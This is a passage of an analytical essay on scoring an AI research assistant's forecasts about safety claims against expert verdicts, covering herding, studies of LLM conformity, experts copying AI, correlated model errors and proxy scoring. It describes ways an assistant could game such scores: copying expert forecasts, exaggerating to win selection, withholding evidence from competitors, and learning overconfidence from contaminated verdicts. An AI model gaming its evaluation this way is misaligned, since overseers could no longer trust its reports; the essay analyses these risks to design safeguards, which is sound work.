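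Part of the jump came from Birge's optimism about the 1935 experiment, whose more scattered readings he had set aside as unreliable. With those included, its margin would have been about 13, and the modern value would have been only 1.3 margins away. Physicists' most famous story of herding may also be exaggerated. Richard Feynman used to say that measurements of the electron's charge rose slowly from Robert Millikan's low value because later physicists were reluctant to disagree with him. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* plots the data and finds only two experiments using other methods that seem tied to Millikan's figure. Experiments that repeated his method relied on an uncertain value for the viscosity of air, so they could have shared an error without herding.

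People who needed an accurate speed of light for practical work exposed the error in the official value. During the Second World War, engineers who guided British bombers by radar found that this value gave systematic errors in position. Carl Aslakson later found a similar discrepancy while surveying distances by radar. Claims in AI safety may be corrected in the same way if developers rely on them in working systems, though for some claims the first sign of error could be an accident.

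### Rewarding an edge over the experts

A model can look like a skilled forecaster by copying people's forecasts. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that human forecasts often appear in a model's training text or search results. They recommend measuring how much a model outperforms the human crowd, and suggest that testers could then openly give the model the crowd's forecasts. The protocol makes a similar comparison by subtracting the assistant's score from the experts' score on the same claim.

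As noted earlier, this subtraction doesn't change the assistant's best report, but it does show how little herding earns. Let *c* be the experts' forecast in 2026, *r* the assistant's report and *a* the chance that the panel upholds the claim. The uncertainty term, *a*(1 − *a*), cancels, so the assistant's expected gain is

(*c* − *a*)² − (*r* − *a*)².

The expected gain is largest when *r* equals *a*. If the experts are certain to learn the truth, *a* is 0.63 and the assistant's expected gain over their 0.3 is 0.11. If there is an even chance that they reject the claim regardless of the truth, *a* is 0.32 and the expected gain is less than 0.001. Using the experts' forecast of the verdict, 0.15, as the baseline would raise that gain to about 0.03. Subtraction therefore makes herding easy to spot, since an assistant that copies the baseline gains exactly zero, but it doesn't give the assistant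 more incentive to report its true belief.

The baseline must be the score of the experts' average forecast, not the average of their individual scores. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that a forecaster who knows nothing can beat the average of the individual scores by copying the average forecast. Suppose one expert says 0.1, another says 0.5, and forecasts are scored by squared error, so lower is better. If the claim is true, the experts score 0.81 and 0.25, which average 0.53, while someone who copies their average forecast of 0.3 scores 0.49. If it is false, the experts' scores average 0.13 and the copier scores 0.09, so the copier gains 0.04 either way.

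Sempere and Lawsen also show that forecasters judged on their average advantage over the crowd can score better by skipping some questions, even when they know the answer. If the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and a forecaster is certain that it won't happen, answering beats the crowd's score by only 0.0025, which would lower a good forecaster's average. The laboratory should therefore choose the claims itself and require an answer to each.

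Prizes for the top few forecasters push forecasts away from prevailing opinion, towards exaggeration. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that forecasters in a winner-takes-all contest move away from the common expectation because a winning forecast is worth less when many others share it. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who structured the answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each one.

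The same thing could happen when a developer tests several assistants and keeps the one with the best score. Suppose ten assistants forecast fifty claims that all depend on whether one family of training methods survives, and the methods have an even chance of surviving. Nine assistants honestly report 50% for every claim and score 0.25. The tenth assumes that the methods will survive and reports every answer with certainty. It scores 0 if they survive and 1 if they don't, so its expected score is 0.5, twice as bad as that of the others. The developer still has an even chance of keeping it, because it gets the best score whenever the methods survive.

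This pressure rewards any departure from the crowd, whether or not the assistant has evidence for it, so it doesn't usefully cancel herding. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that one lucky bet can't decide the ranking. The developer could also give credit in proportion to the score instead of keeping only the top scorer.

Competition can also discourage people from sharing evidence. Sempere and Lawsen quote a top-ten forecaster on the forecasting site Metaculus who comments less on tournaments with cash prizes after realising that "it's better for me not to share". An assistant would face the same incentive if the experts read its evidence before giving their baseline forecasts, because they would adopt its best points and reduce its gain. The laboratory can avoid this by recording the experts' forecasts before asking the assistant for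 its evidence.

### Do language models conform?

Training on a score would build on a model's existing habits. Researchers have measured one of these, going along with a group, by adapting an experiment that the psychologist Solomon Asch ran in the 1950s. Asch asked people which of three lines matched another in length, after several actors all gave the same wrong answer. People went along with the actors on about 32% of these trials, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026).

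*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested 23 open models, all much smaller than today's best. Each model answered questions alone, then again after reading that other models had agreed on a different answer. The table shows how often a model switched from a correct answer to the wrong one the other models gave.

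| Type of question | One wrong peer | Four wrong peers |
|---|---|---|
| Broad academic knowledge, multiple choice | 11.2% | 22.8% |
| Difficult science, multiple choice | 36.5% | 54.8% |
| Short factual questions, no options given | 42.5% | 71.0% |

Some of the abandoned answers were lucky guesses. But even when a model had already kept its answer against one wrong peer, four wrong peers changed 14.7% of those answers on academic knowledge and 34.4% on difficult science. Models conformed most on subjects where they were least accurate and on facts they could not check. Claims about AI systems that nobody has built are also hard to check, so these results suggest that models may be especially likely to follow others on the questions that laboratories would score by later consensus.

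Much stronger models also conform, but only to answers they find plausible. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled in the blank in a sentence 100 times, for example with a word describing the view from a mountain. It then chose between words, first alone and later after reading that the other participants had all picked the word it chose less often.

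When ten participants favoured a word that the model had sometimes written itself, that word's share of the model's choices rose by 49 percentage points on average. The rise for such words ranged from 33 points for Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. For new words, the average rise was 30 points if the word was close in meaning to the model's favourite and zero if it was far from it. Swapping one suitable word for another does no harm, so this doesn't show that the models would give up a well-supported belief. But the models were easily moved when both answers were plausible, and experts usually disagree about claims of that kind.

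Models may defer most to people described as experts. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four older models yes-or-no questions along with a unanimous answer attributed to nine others. On reading-comprehension questions, the models followed a wrong answer 36.5% of the time if it supposedly came from experts and 16.0% if it supposedly came from other language models. On moral judgments, the figures were 63.9% and 38.7%. The models had no information showing that the supposed experts were right only half the time, and trusting nine real experts would often be sensible.

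Models' choices don't always match the trust they express. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), older models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms, but tended to choose the algorithm when they had to bet on one. None of these experiments tests whether years of scoring against expert verdicts would make a model conform more. They do show that an assistant could start with a tendency to conform, which the score would reward whenever the experts were slow to change.

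### Asking for an independent impression

One remedy is to ask the assistant for two beliefs. Its independent impression is what its own evidence suggests, leaving aside what other people think. Its all-things-considered view also takes their opinions into account. If the evidence favours failure four to one and the assistant has no other reason to lean either way, its independent impression is an 80% chance of failure. Its all-things-considered view is 63%, because the assistant also gives weight to the experts' estimate of 30%. The assistant can report both honestly, and both differ from its forecast of the verdict.

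The impression is useful because it can show the laboratory evidence that is not apparent from the other numbers, but it is easy to misuse. Suppose half of the assistant's case comes from a study that the experts have already taken into account, and only the rest, which favours failure two to one, is new. The combined odds of failure should then be 6 to 7, or 46%, not 63%. Unless the assistant says which evidence it thinks the experts lack, the laboratory will count some evidence twice.

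Physicists use a similar precaution called blind analysis. William Fairbank's group had measured electric charges on small metal spheres at very close to a third of an electron's charge, as expected for particles called quarks. The group then added a secret random amount to the data and repeated the calculations, so nobody could tell whether a result matched expectations until the work was finished. Jeng reports that the new values were 0.19 and 0.25 of an electron's charge, which fitted no major theory.

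An assistant can likewise give its impression before it sees the experts' opinions. Hussain and Nielbo's results suggest that this would work better than showing it the opinions and telling it to resist them. On academic knowledge, the strongest such instruction from earlier research helped models keep 7.9 percentage points more of their correct answers, but made them accept 15.3 points fewer corrections from peers who were right. Working through the problem before answering improved both figures, but only in subjects such as mathematics, where the models could often derive the answer themselves.

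For the all-things-considered view, the laboratory should show the assistant what others think. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026), which tested forecasts of the words companies would use in investor calls, found that models were better calibrated when they treated the market's probability as a baseline to evaluate. Separate forecasts can add information even when the crowd is more accurate. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), an AI system did slightly worse than the prices in a set of active prediction markets, but a blend that gave the system about a third of the weight did better than either alone. These questions were all resolved fairly soon, and the market prices came from people betting on the answers, so a blend with expert opinion on AI safety might need quite different weights.

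Scoring the impression against the verdict would turn it into another forecast of the verdict. Scoring a blend of the impression and the experts' estimate would make the assistant exaggerate. If the experts' 30% had two-thirds of the weight, the assistant would have to report an impression of about 130% to bring the blend up to its own belief of 63%, so its best option would be to report 100%. If the impression were not scored, the assistant would have no incentive to make it accurate, as with an unscored belief, though peer prediction might provide one.

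The laboratory can at least test whether the impression is independent. It tells the assistant in one session that experts give the claim a 30% chance, and in another that they give it 70%. In each session it asks for both the assistant's impression and its all-things-considered view. The all-things-considered view should rise from 63% to 90%, while the impression should stay at 80%. If the impression rises too, it partly reflects what the assistant has just read. The test can't detect opinions that the assistant absorbed during training, because those are present in both sessions.

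## What if the experts rely on the same AI?

An assistant can copy the experts, but the experts can also copy the assistant. If enough of them do, its mistakes enter the verdict and the laboratory counts them as correct answers. A verdict can become contaminated in four ways:

- Experts read the assistant's answer and adopt it.
- Many experts separately consult the same model or close relatives of it, so their mistakes coincide even if none of them has seen the recorded answer.
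- The assistant or a related model writes studies that the experts treat as evidence.
- An AI system helps the panel to summarise the evidence, draft the verdict or decide it.

Scientists already hope to use AI in all of these ways. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, sort those hopes into four roles. An Oracle reads and summarises the literature, a Surrogate supplies data such as simulated survey answers, a Quant analyses data, and an Arbiter reviews papers. Surrogates and Quants would produce more papers, increasing the demand for Oracles to summarise them and Arbiters to judge them. By 2032, one family of models could fill all four roles for the same claim.

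### How much copying it takes

Suppose a large panel votes on a yes-or-no claim. A share *a* of the members copy the AI's answer, and the rest judge independently, each with a probability *r* of being right. When the AI is wrong, the only members who vote correctly are the independent ones who get it right, and they make up (1 − *a*)*r* of the panel. The AI's wrong answer wins if that is less than half:

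(1 − *a*)*r* < 1/2, which means *a* > (*r* − 1/2)/*r*.

If independent panel members are right 60% of the time, the AI's mistakes become the majority answer once more than 17% of the panel copies the AI. If they are right 80% of the time, the threshold is 37.5%. Both thresholds are below half because some independent members make the same mistake on their own.

In a very large panel, copying does no harm until it passes the threshold, after which it decides every verdict. The change is more gradual in a panel of fifteen. The assumed accuracy of independent members in the table is 80%.

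| Members who copy the AI | Chance that the majority upholds a wrong answer from the AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 6 | 56% |

Copying also distorts what the laboratory learns about the AI's confidence. Suppose the assistant answers 100 questions with 70% confidence and gets 70 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. Past the threshold, a large panel agrees with all 100 answers. The assistant now looks underconfident, with an average Brier score of 0.09 instead of 0.21. If the developer trains it on these verdicts, it will learn to report 100% confidence. Its recorded score will then improve to a perfect 0, but its score against the truth will worsen to 0.30.

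Comparing the assistant with the experts' earlier forecasts can worsen the problem. Suppose the experts gave a false claim a 30% chance in 2026 and the assistant gave it 70%. With a correct verdict, the experts would score 0.09 and the assistant 0.49. If the panel copies the assistant and upholds the claim, the scores swap, and the laboratory treats the assistant's mistake as an insight.

Requiring 80% agreement before a claim counts as settled, as the twelve-of-fifteen rule does, introduces a different bias. If independent members are right 90% of the time, a large panel settles every claim that the AI gets right. When the AI is wrong, the correct answer reaches 80% only if at most 11% of members copy the AI, and the wrong answer reaches 80% only if at least 78% do. If the share who copy falls between those figures, the claims that the AI gets wrong stay open, so its record on settled claims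 is again perfect even though the panel has upheld none of its mistakes.

Averaging the members' probabilities is safer. If the AI reports *p*, a fraction *a* of the panel repeats *p*, and the independent members average *m*, the AI's score is (1 − *a*)²(*p* − *m*)². An AI that says 0.9 when the independent members average 0.1 scores 0.64 if nobody copies it but only 0.16 if half the panel does, so copying makes its mistakes look smaller. However, the AI gains nothing by exaggerating, because its best report is still the average it expects from the independent members.

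### How many experts use AI, and how many follow it?

Most researchers now use AI for some of their work. Elsevier, a scientific publisher, reports in *How AI is transforming researchers' daily work* that 58% had done so by 2025, up from 37% a year earlier. Digital Watch's *Most German researchers now use AI* puts the share at about 80% among more than 6,200 researchers at Germany's Max Planck and Fraunhofer societies. Testing ideas was among their most common uses (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2025). In a spring 2026 survey of 322 members of a public policy research association, summarised by PolicyViz (2026), 84% had used an AI assistant for research in the past year and a third used one daily.

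Many of these people may be consulting the same model. In an earlier survey reported in The Decoder's *Scientists see potential in AI but hesitate to embrace it, survey finds*, 81% of the researchers who used AI used ChatGPT.

None of these figures is an estimate of *a*, since a researcher can use AI to write code or correct grammar and still judge a claim independently. Some uses that could affect a verdict are also less common. About 23% of researchers in a 2025 survey used AI to search for literature, according to the Kharkiv Polytechnic Institute library's *Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Researchers from Springer Nature*.

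Researchers can measure copying by giving experts wrong advice and seeing how many follow it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues did this with 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

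| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Implied share copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37% |

The last column comes from the copying model. A member of the panel is right with probability *a* + (1 − *a*)*r* when the AI is right and (1 − *a*)*r* when it is wrong, so the difference between these probabilities is *a*. For the very experienced radiologists, the figures imply an *r* of 72% and a threshold of 31%. The 37% who copied would exceed that threshold. These estimates are rough because the rating scale has more than two categories and some mammograms may have been harder than others. According to the review, the results should also not be applied directly to practice, since the AI system was simulated.

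Training experts to use AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult advice from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors offered error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%.

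Outside such experiments, the effect can be hard to find. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in a working health service where some doctors received an AI-written report on each patient. A classifier could hardly distinguish their notes from those of doctors who received no report, so there was little sign of copying. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions helped less experienced doctors but made no difference to specialists.

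In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for signs that forecasters on Metaculus were copying AI models, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than Spiro would expect if people and models were both moving towards the truth. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Spiro estimated. These forecasters were also much more accurate than the models Spiro used, so they had little reason to defer to them.

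The specialists on a safety panel may therefore copy the AI less than the radiologists did. But the doctors in these studies could investigate their patients' conditions. A panel judging whether a powerful model is hiding its intentions would have much less to check the AI's answer against.

### Different models often make the same mistakes

If the experts consulted several unrelated models, the models' errors might cancel out. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this idea on more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered some 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

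*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the others often outvoted it. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Both studies may overstate the problem, because a mistake in the answer key would also look like many models agreeing on a wrong answer.

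Forecasts show a similar pattern. Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. For human forecasters, Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical. Some of the models' correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could have foreseen produces a similar error in every sensible forecast. Still, an expert who checked one model's forecast against the other two would have learned little.

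The arithmetic of shared errors explains why choosing a model from another company helps so little. If two models accept false claims at rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

*e*₁*e*₂ + *ρ*√[*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂)].

If two models each err on 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both would err on 4% of those claims. A correlation of 0.36 between their errors raises this to 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it only to 8.2%, while lowering both error rates to 15% with the correlation still at 0.36 reduces it to 6.8%.

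*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives this formula and tests it on 15 open models, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The paper also cites a finding that a panel of nine leading models provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

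Shared errors matter even more if an AI helps decide the verdict. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers in place of the answer key. The judging model overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers as wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

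### AI-written evidence

A panel that never consults an AI may still read papers written with one. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Researchers who began writing with language models increased their output by 24% to 89%, depending on their field and background. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to be published later in a journal or conference if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were written with its help. Panel members can therefore no longer treat polished writing as a sign of careful work.

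Extra papers add little evidence if they share a weakness. Suppose AI agents related to the assistant write ten studies of the new training method, all using the same faulty test for deception. A panel that counted them as ten independent results would be far too confident. Messeri and Crockett warn that this kind of uniformity can be hard to see from inside a field. Scientists may come to favour questions that AI tools can answer, and wrongly believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis.

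There is some evidence that science narrows when researchers use AI. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences to compare research that used AI with research that didn't. The AI research covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics, tended to concentrate in areas with plentiful data, and was followed by 22% less engagement between scientists. Most of it used older kinds of machine learning, though, so the results may not hold for language models.

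Evidence is mixed on whether papers have become more alike since ChatGPT's release. *More of the same?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) compared passages in more than 26,000 papers with other recent work and found that the share of text closely resembling earlier papers rose from about 0.4% in 2015–2020 to 1.3% in 2025. The rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and the study did not establish its cause. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) found little change in the diversity of topics across 2.5 million papers. An apparent decline in biomedicine came largely from standard wording about licences and authors' contributions, and computer science had been narrowing steadily since well before 2022.

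Individual scientists may even be exploring more widely. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) followed 775,323 scientists and found that they published across more distant fields after 2022. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that research using AI scores higher on measures of novelty, and Kusumegi and colleagues found that scientists who adopt language models cite more varied work. Science as a whole could still be narrowing somewhat, because many scientists could each move into a field that is new to them but end up in the same few fields. But the evidence so far doesn't show that language models have made science much less diverse.

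Narrowing could become more serious if models learn from experts who learned from models. Suppose one experiment favours a claim by two to one, and every expert has seen it. An AI trained on their papers also gives the claim odds of two to one. If the experts mistake the AI's output for independent evidence, they multiply the two and get odds of four to one. The next model learns those odds, and the experts combine them with the original experiment to reach eight to one. Their confidence has risen from 67% to 89% without any new evidence.

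*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models *n* people who keep making their own observations and also consult one AI that learns from them all. The AI gives each person's belief a weight *λ*₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight *λ*₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The paper proves that if *nλ*₁*λ*₂ is greater than 1, the group is certain to settle on a wrong answer, because the double-counted opinions outgrow the new observations. With 100 people, this happens when both weights are above 0.1. The result assumes that nobody corrects for the double-counting, and Qiu and colleagues note that fact-checking and other independent sources of knowledge counteract the effect.

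Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users is mixed. In the logs of 167,062 chatbot users, the variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion turned downwards after each of three model updates. But over the whole period, it fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence, and it comes from the general public rather than from scientists weighing experiments.

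Using several AI systems may slow the process. Hodel (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed set of training data among different numbers of models and retrained them on their own output for ten rounds. Groups of several models performed better in the long run than a single model. This suggests that a field would lose less knowledge if its researchers used a variety of models, even though the models share many errors.

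### When deferring to AI is reasonable

Experts who follow a reliable source are often right to do so. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with access to a language model scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without access, so the doctors who had it would have done better if they had followed it more often. In Schoenegger and Park (2024), *AI-Augmented Predictions*, an AI assistant improved people's forecasts by 24% to 28%, even when researchers had designed it to be overconfident. The case for deference is stronger now that the best AI forecasters perform about as well as superforecasters.

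Deferring to the assistant can therefore make the experts' verdict more accurate. If the assistant is right 95% of the time and an independent panel would be right only 80% of the time, a panel that copies the assistant is the better guide to whether the training method will fail. But that panel's verdicts can't test the assistant, because they would match its answers even if it were right only 60% of the time.

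The score can still work when experts rely heavily on AI, provided they follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. The threshold in the copying model depends only on how many members follow the AI's mistakes. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a trial in which an AI system and a supervising cardiologist together made fewer errors overall. Cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of the system's responses, and supervision caught most of them. A safety panel may catch a smaller share, because Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to contain the kind of errors that reviewers tend to miss.

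The score is also sound if the assistant persuades the experts with evidence that they check for themselves. If it points out a flaw in an experiment, and researchers repeat the experiment without the flaw and get a different result, the panel should change its mind. The verdict is contaminated in the strict sense because the assistant helped to produce it, but if the assistant had been wrong, the repeat experiment would probably have shown that.

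Deference also does little harm if the assistant's accuracy is already known from other questions. Past the copying threshold, an assistant that is right 99% of the time will appear to be right 100% of the time, an error of only one percentage point. But a laboratory that already knew the assistant's accuracy on similar claims would have little need for the panel's score.

### Sealed forecasts and panels without AI

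The protocol hides the assistant's probability from the judges, so they can't copy it. But they can still rely on papers that the assistant helped to write, or ask its successor the same question, which may produce the same answer. Sealing the probability also conflicts with the purpose of the exercise. If the assistant gives a method an 80% chance of failing because it has found a flaw, other researchers need to know about the flaw. The laboratory can publish the evidence and seal only the number, but much of the assistant's influence on the judges may come from the evidence.

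A better use of sealing is to measure that influence. The laboratory could publish the assistant's answers and reasons for a random half of the claims and seal the rest. If the panel later agreed with 85% of the published answers and 70% of the sealed ones, publication would probably have swayed it. But with 50 claims in each half, a gap of about eight points could easily arise by chance, so even a 15-point gap would be only suggestive. The comparison also wouldn't show whether the panel had copied the assistant or learned from it. To tell these apart, the laboratory would need claims with known answers and some deliberately wrong advice, as in the radiology experiment.

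A panel that works without AI gives stronger protection. Even if it is less accurate than a panel that defers to the assistant, it is better for scoring the assistant because its mistakes are easier to correct for. Suppose the assistant gives each of 100 claims a 70% chance of being true, and 70 are. An unaided panel that accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones will accept 56 true claims and six false ones, or 62 in all. A laboratory that knew those two acceptance rates could calculate the share of claims that are true: (0.62 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.7. A panel that copied the assistant would accept all 100 claims, and no one could work out from its verdicts how many were true.

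Such panels may be hard to assemble in 2032. The laboratory can forbid AI while the judges deliberate, but by then they will have spent six years using AI every day and reading papers written with it. It could ask each judge to name the studies that most influenced the decision, then pay a team that doesn't use the assistant or related models to repeat the most important ones. This is expensive, but only this precaution deals directly with AI-written evidence.

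### Second opinions from unrelated models

Unrelated models are a weak substitute for independent judges, but they can help people notice mistakes. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors received ChatGPT's advice on six cases, with serious errors deliberately added to the advice on three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on medical tests and a traffic light showing how accurate three models from other families rated the advice. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, but the trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from the traffic light. The other models also had an easier task than they would on a safety panel, because the researchers had planted the errors and the models had no particular reason to share them.

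Discussion between models can also help if they are different enough. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a review, reports that discussion improved the accuracy of mixed groups of models but not of groups made up of copies of one model.

Some shared errors can be detected through contradictions, without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of statements of which exactly one must be true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If two models both accept both statements, they share an error. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, the test can't distinguish them from two models that are right. The test caught between 5% and 78% of shared errors, depending on the models and how the researchers read their judgments.

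Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to find false claims among those that two models both accepted. Given one false claim and one true one, it scored the false one as riskier 82% of the time on subjects it had been trained on, but only about 65% of the time on new subjects. Claims about future AI systems would be a new subject.

### Checking against experiments and proofs

The best protection is to settle some of the claims without relying on anyone's opinion. Kim and colleagues advise researchers who use AI judges to measure, against true answers, how much each judge overrates each model. The laboratory can do the same with an expert panel if the panel judges a random sample of the testable claims before seeing the results. Comparing the panel's verdicts with the results gives its error rates, and scoring the assistant against both gives a measure of contamination.

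A small sample of experiments can expose severe contamination. If the panel agrees with every answer the assistant gives, the assistant is either almost always right or being copied. An assistant that is right 70% of the time has less than a 3% chance of getting ten independent claims all right, so ten experiments would usually be enough to show that its perfect record is false. Milder contamination takes more experiments to detect. If the assistant is right 80% of the time according to the panel but only 70% of the time in fact, the laboratory would need about 80 experiments before the gap was twice as large as chance would typically produce.

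These checks work only if the experiments are independent of the assistant. If related models design the tests, run them and interpret the results, the same mistake about how to recognise deception could affect both the forecast and the result. The laboratory should have people, or at least a very different system, design the tests and rerun a sample of them.

Computer-checked proofs avoid this problem, because a small, well-tested program verifies every step, and it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. But someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original claim. For example, an assistant might prove that a monitoring program flags every message on a certain list, when the laboratory wanted to know whether the program catches deception. Few claims about the behaviour of future models can be stated precisely enough to prove, so the laboratory will have to rely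 on experiments for most of them.

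## What can be scored before the experts have settled?

Experiments and proofs can settle some claims early. For the rest, the laboratory has to wait until 2032 for the experts' verdict, and by then it will have chosen, trained and replaced several assistants. Reciprocal scoring, proxy scoring, the Bayesian truth serum and peer prediction could all score the assistant within days by comparing its answer with those other people or models give now. These methods differ in how they treat private evidence, such as a flaw in the training method that only the assistant has detected.

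### Predicting another group's forecast

In reciprocal scoring, forecasters work in separate groups, and each is scored by the squared distance between her forecast and another group's median. Karger and colleagues tested this on questions that would resolve within a month, so they could check the forecasts' accuracy. In June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including the price of oil, new COVID-19 cases in India and the temperature in New York. All could win $100, under rules that differed by group. The errors below are in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, and lower is better.

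| How participants could win | Number of people | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery, regardless of accuracy | 433 | −0.34 |
| Coming closest to the outcomes | 423 | −0.53 |
| Coming closest to a panel of superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 |

People who predicted the panel were about as accurate as people who predicted the outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than the lottery group. On a second measure, which also covered the ranges people gave around their estimates, the people who predicted the panel did slightly worse than those who predicted the outcomes but still better than the lottery group.

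The 17 superforecasters on the panel were themselves competing for accuracy, and their median error was −0.87. Anyone trying to match them was therefore trying to match people who aimed for the right answer and usually came close. For claims about future AI systems, nobody on the panel could be paid for accuracy until the answers were known.

An earlier study in the same paper was closer to the laboratory's situation. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, and how many would die if the government immediately adopted each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. Nobody can count the deaths under a policy that was never adopted, so Karger and colleagues paid forecasters based on how close their estimates were to the other team's median. The teams had no contact, yet their rankings of the policies by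 lives saved correlated at 0.83.

The teams' forecasts agreed but were inaccurate. Without new policies, the median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020, and just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by late September. Both teams also expected a three-week stay-at-home order to save more lives than any other single policy, but several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues point out that the order the teams considered was stricter than most real ones.

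Forecasters could also agree without doing any work. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They could research the question and all say 500 million, do a quick web search and all say 100 million, or do no research and all say zero. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. Karger and colleagues propose including at least one person who is known to do the research every time, so that the others have to do it too. This may be harder to arrange with AI systems, because copies of one model could give matching quick answers without communicating.

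Private evidence is a more serious problem. Karger and colleagues admit this with the example of a forecaster who ignores a foreign-language article, but reply that large teams rarely miss useful evidence. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

That figure doesn't hold when evidence is hard to find. If each person has a 1% chance of finding the article, all 50 miss it about 60% of the time. If they all read the same journals, their chances aren't independent, and a 10% chance each could give the team little more than a 10% chance overall. Even when one person finds the article, the median moves only if she persuades much of her team.

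Reciprocal scoring rewards evidence that other people are about to find anyway. In the earlier example, experts gave the method a 30% chance of failing, and the assistant's evidence raised its estimate to 63%. If the other group's median will move to 63% when the group finds that evidence and stay at 30% otherwise, the assistant's best report is the expected value of that median. That is 63% if the group is almost certain to find the evidence, 43% if the chance is 40%, and 33% if the chance is 10%.

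### Distance from the crowd

Under proxy scoring, forecasters report only their own probability, and the crowd's average, or an adjusted version of it, stands in for the outcome. If the forecaster reports *r* and the crowd's figure is *c*, the score is (*r* − *c*)², where lower is better. In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (2017), Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues prove that this rewards honesty if *c* is unbiased, meaning it equals the true probability on average. The crowd can be wrong about individual questions as long as its errors cancel out.

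If the crowd of experts tends to err in one direction, the best-scoring report shares that error. An assistant that expects the experts to say 30% gets a penalty of 0 for repeating that figure and 0.11 for reporting its own estimate of 63%. The penalty for reporting its own estimate grows as its private evidence moves that estimate further from the experts' figure.

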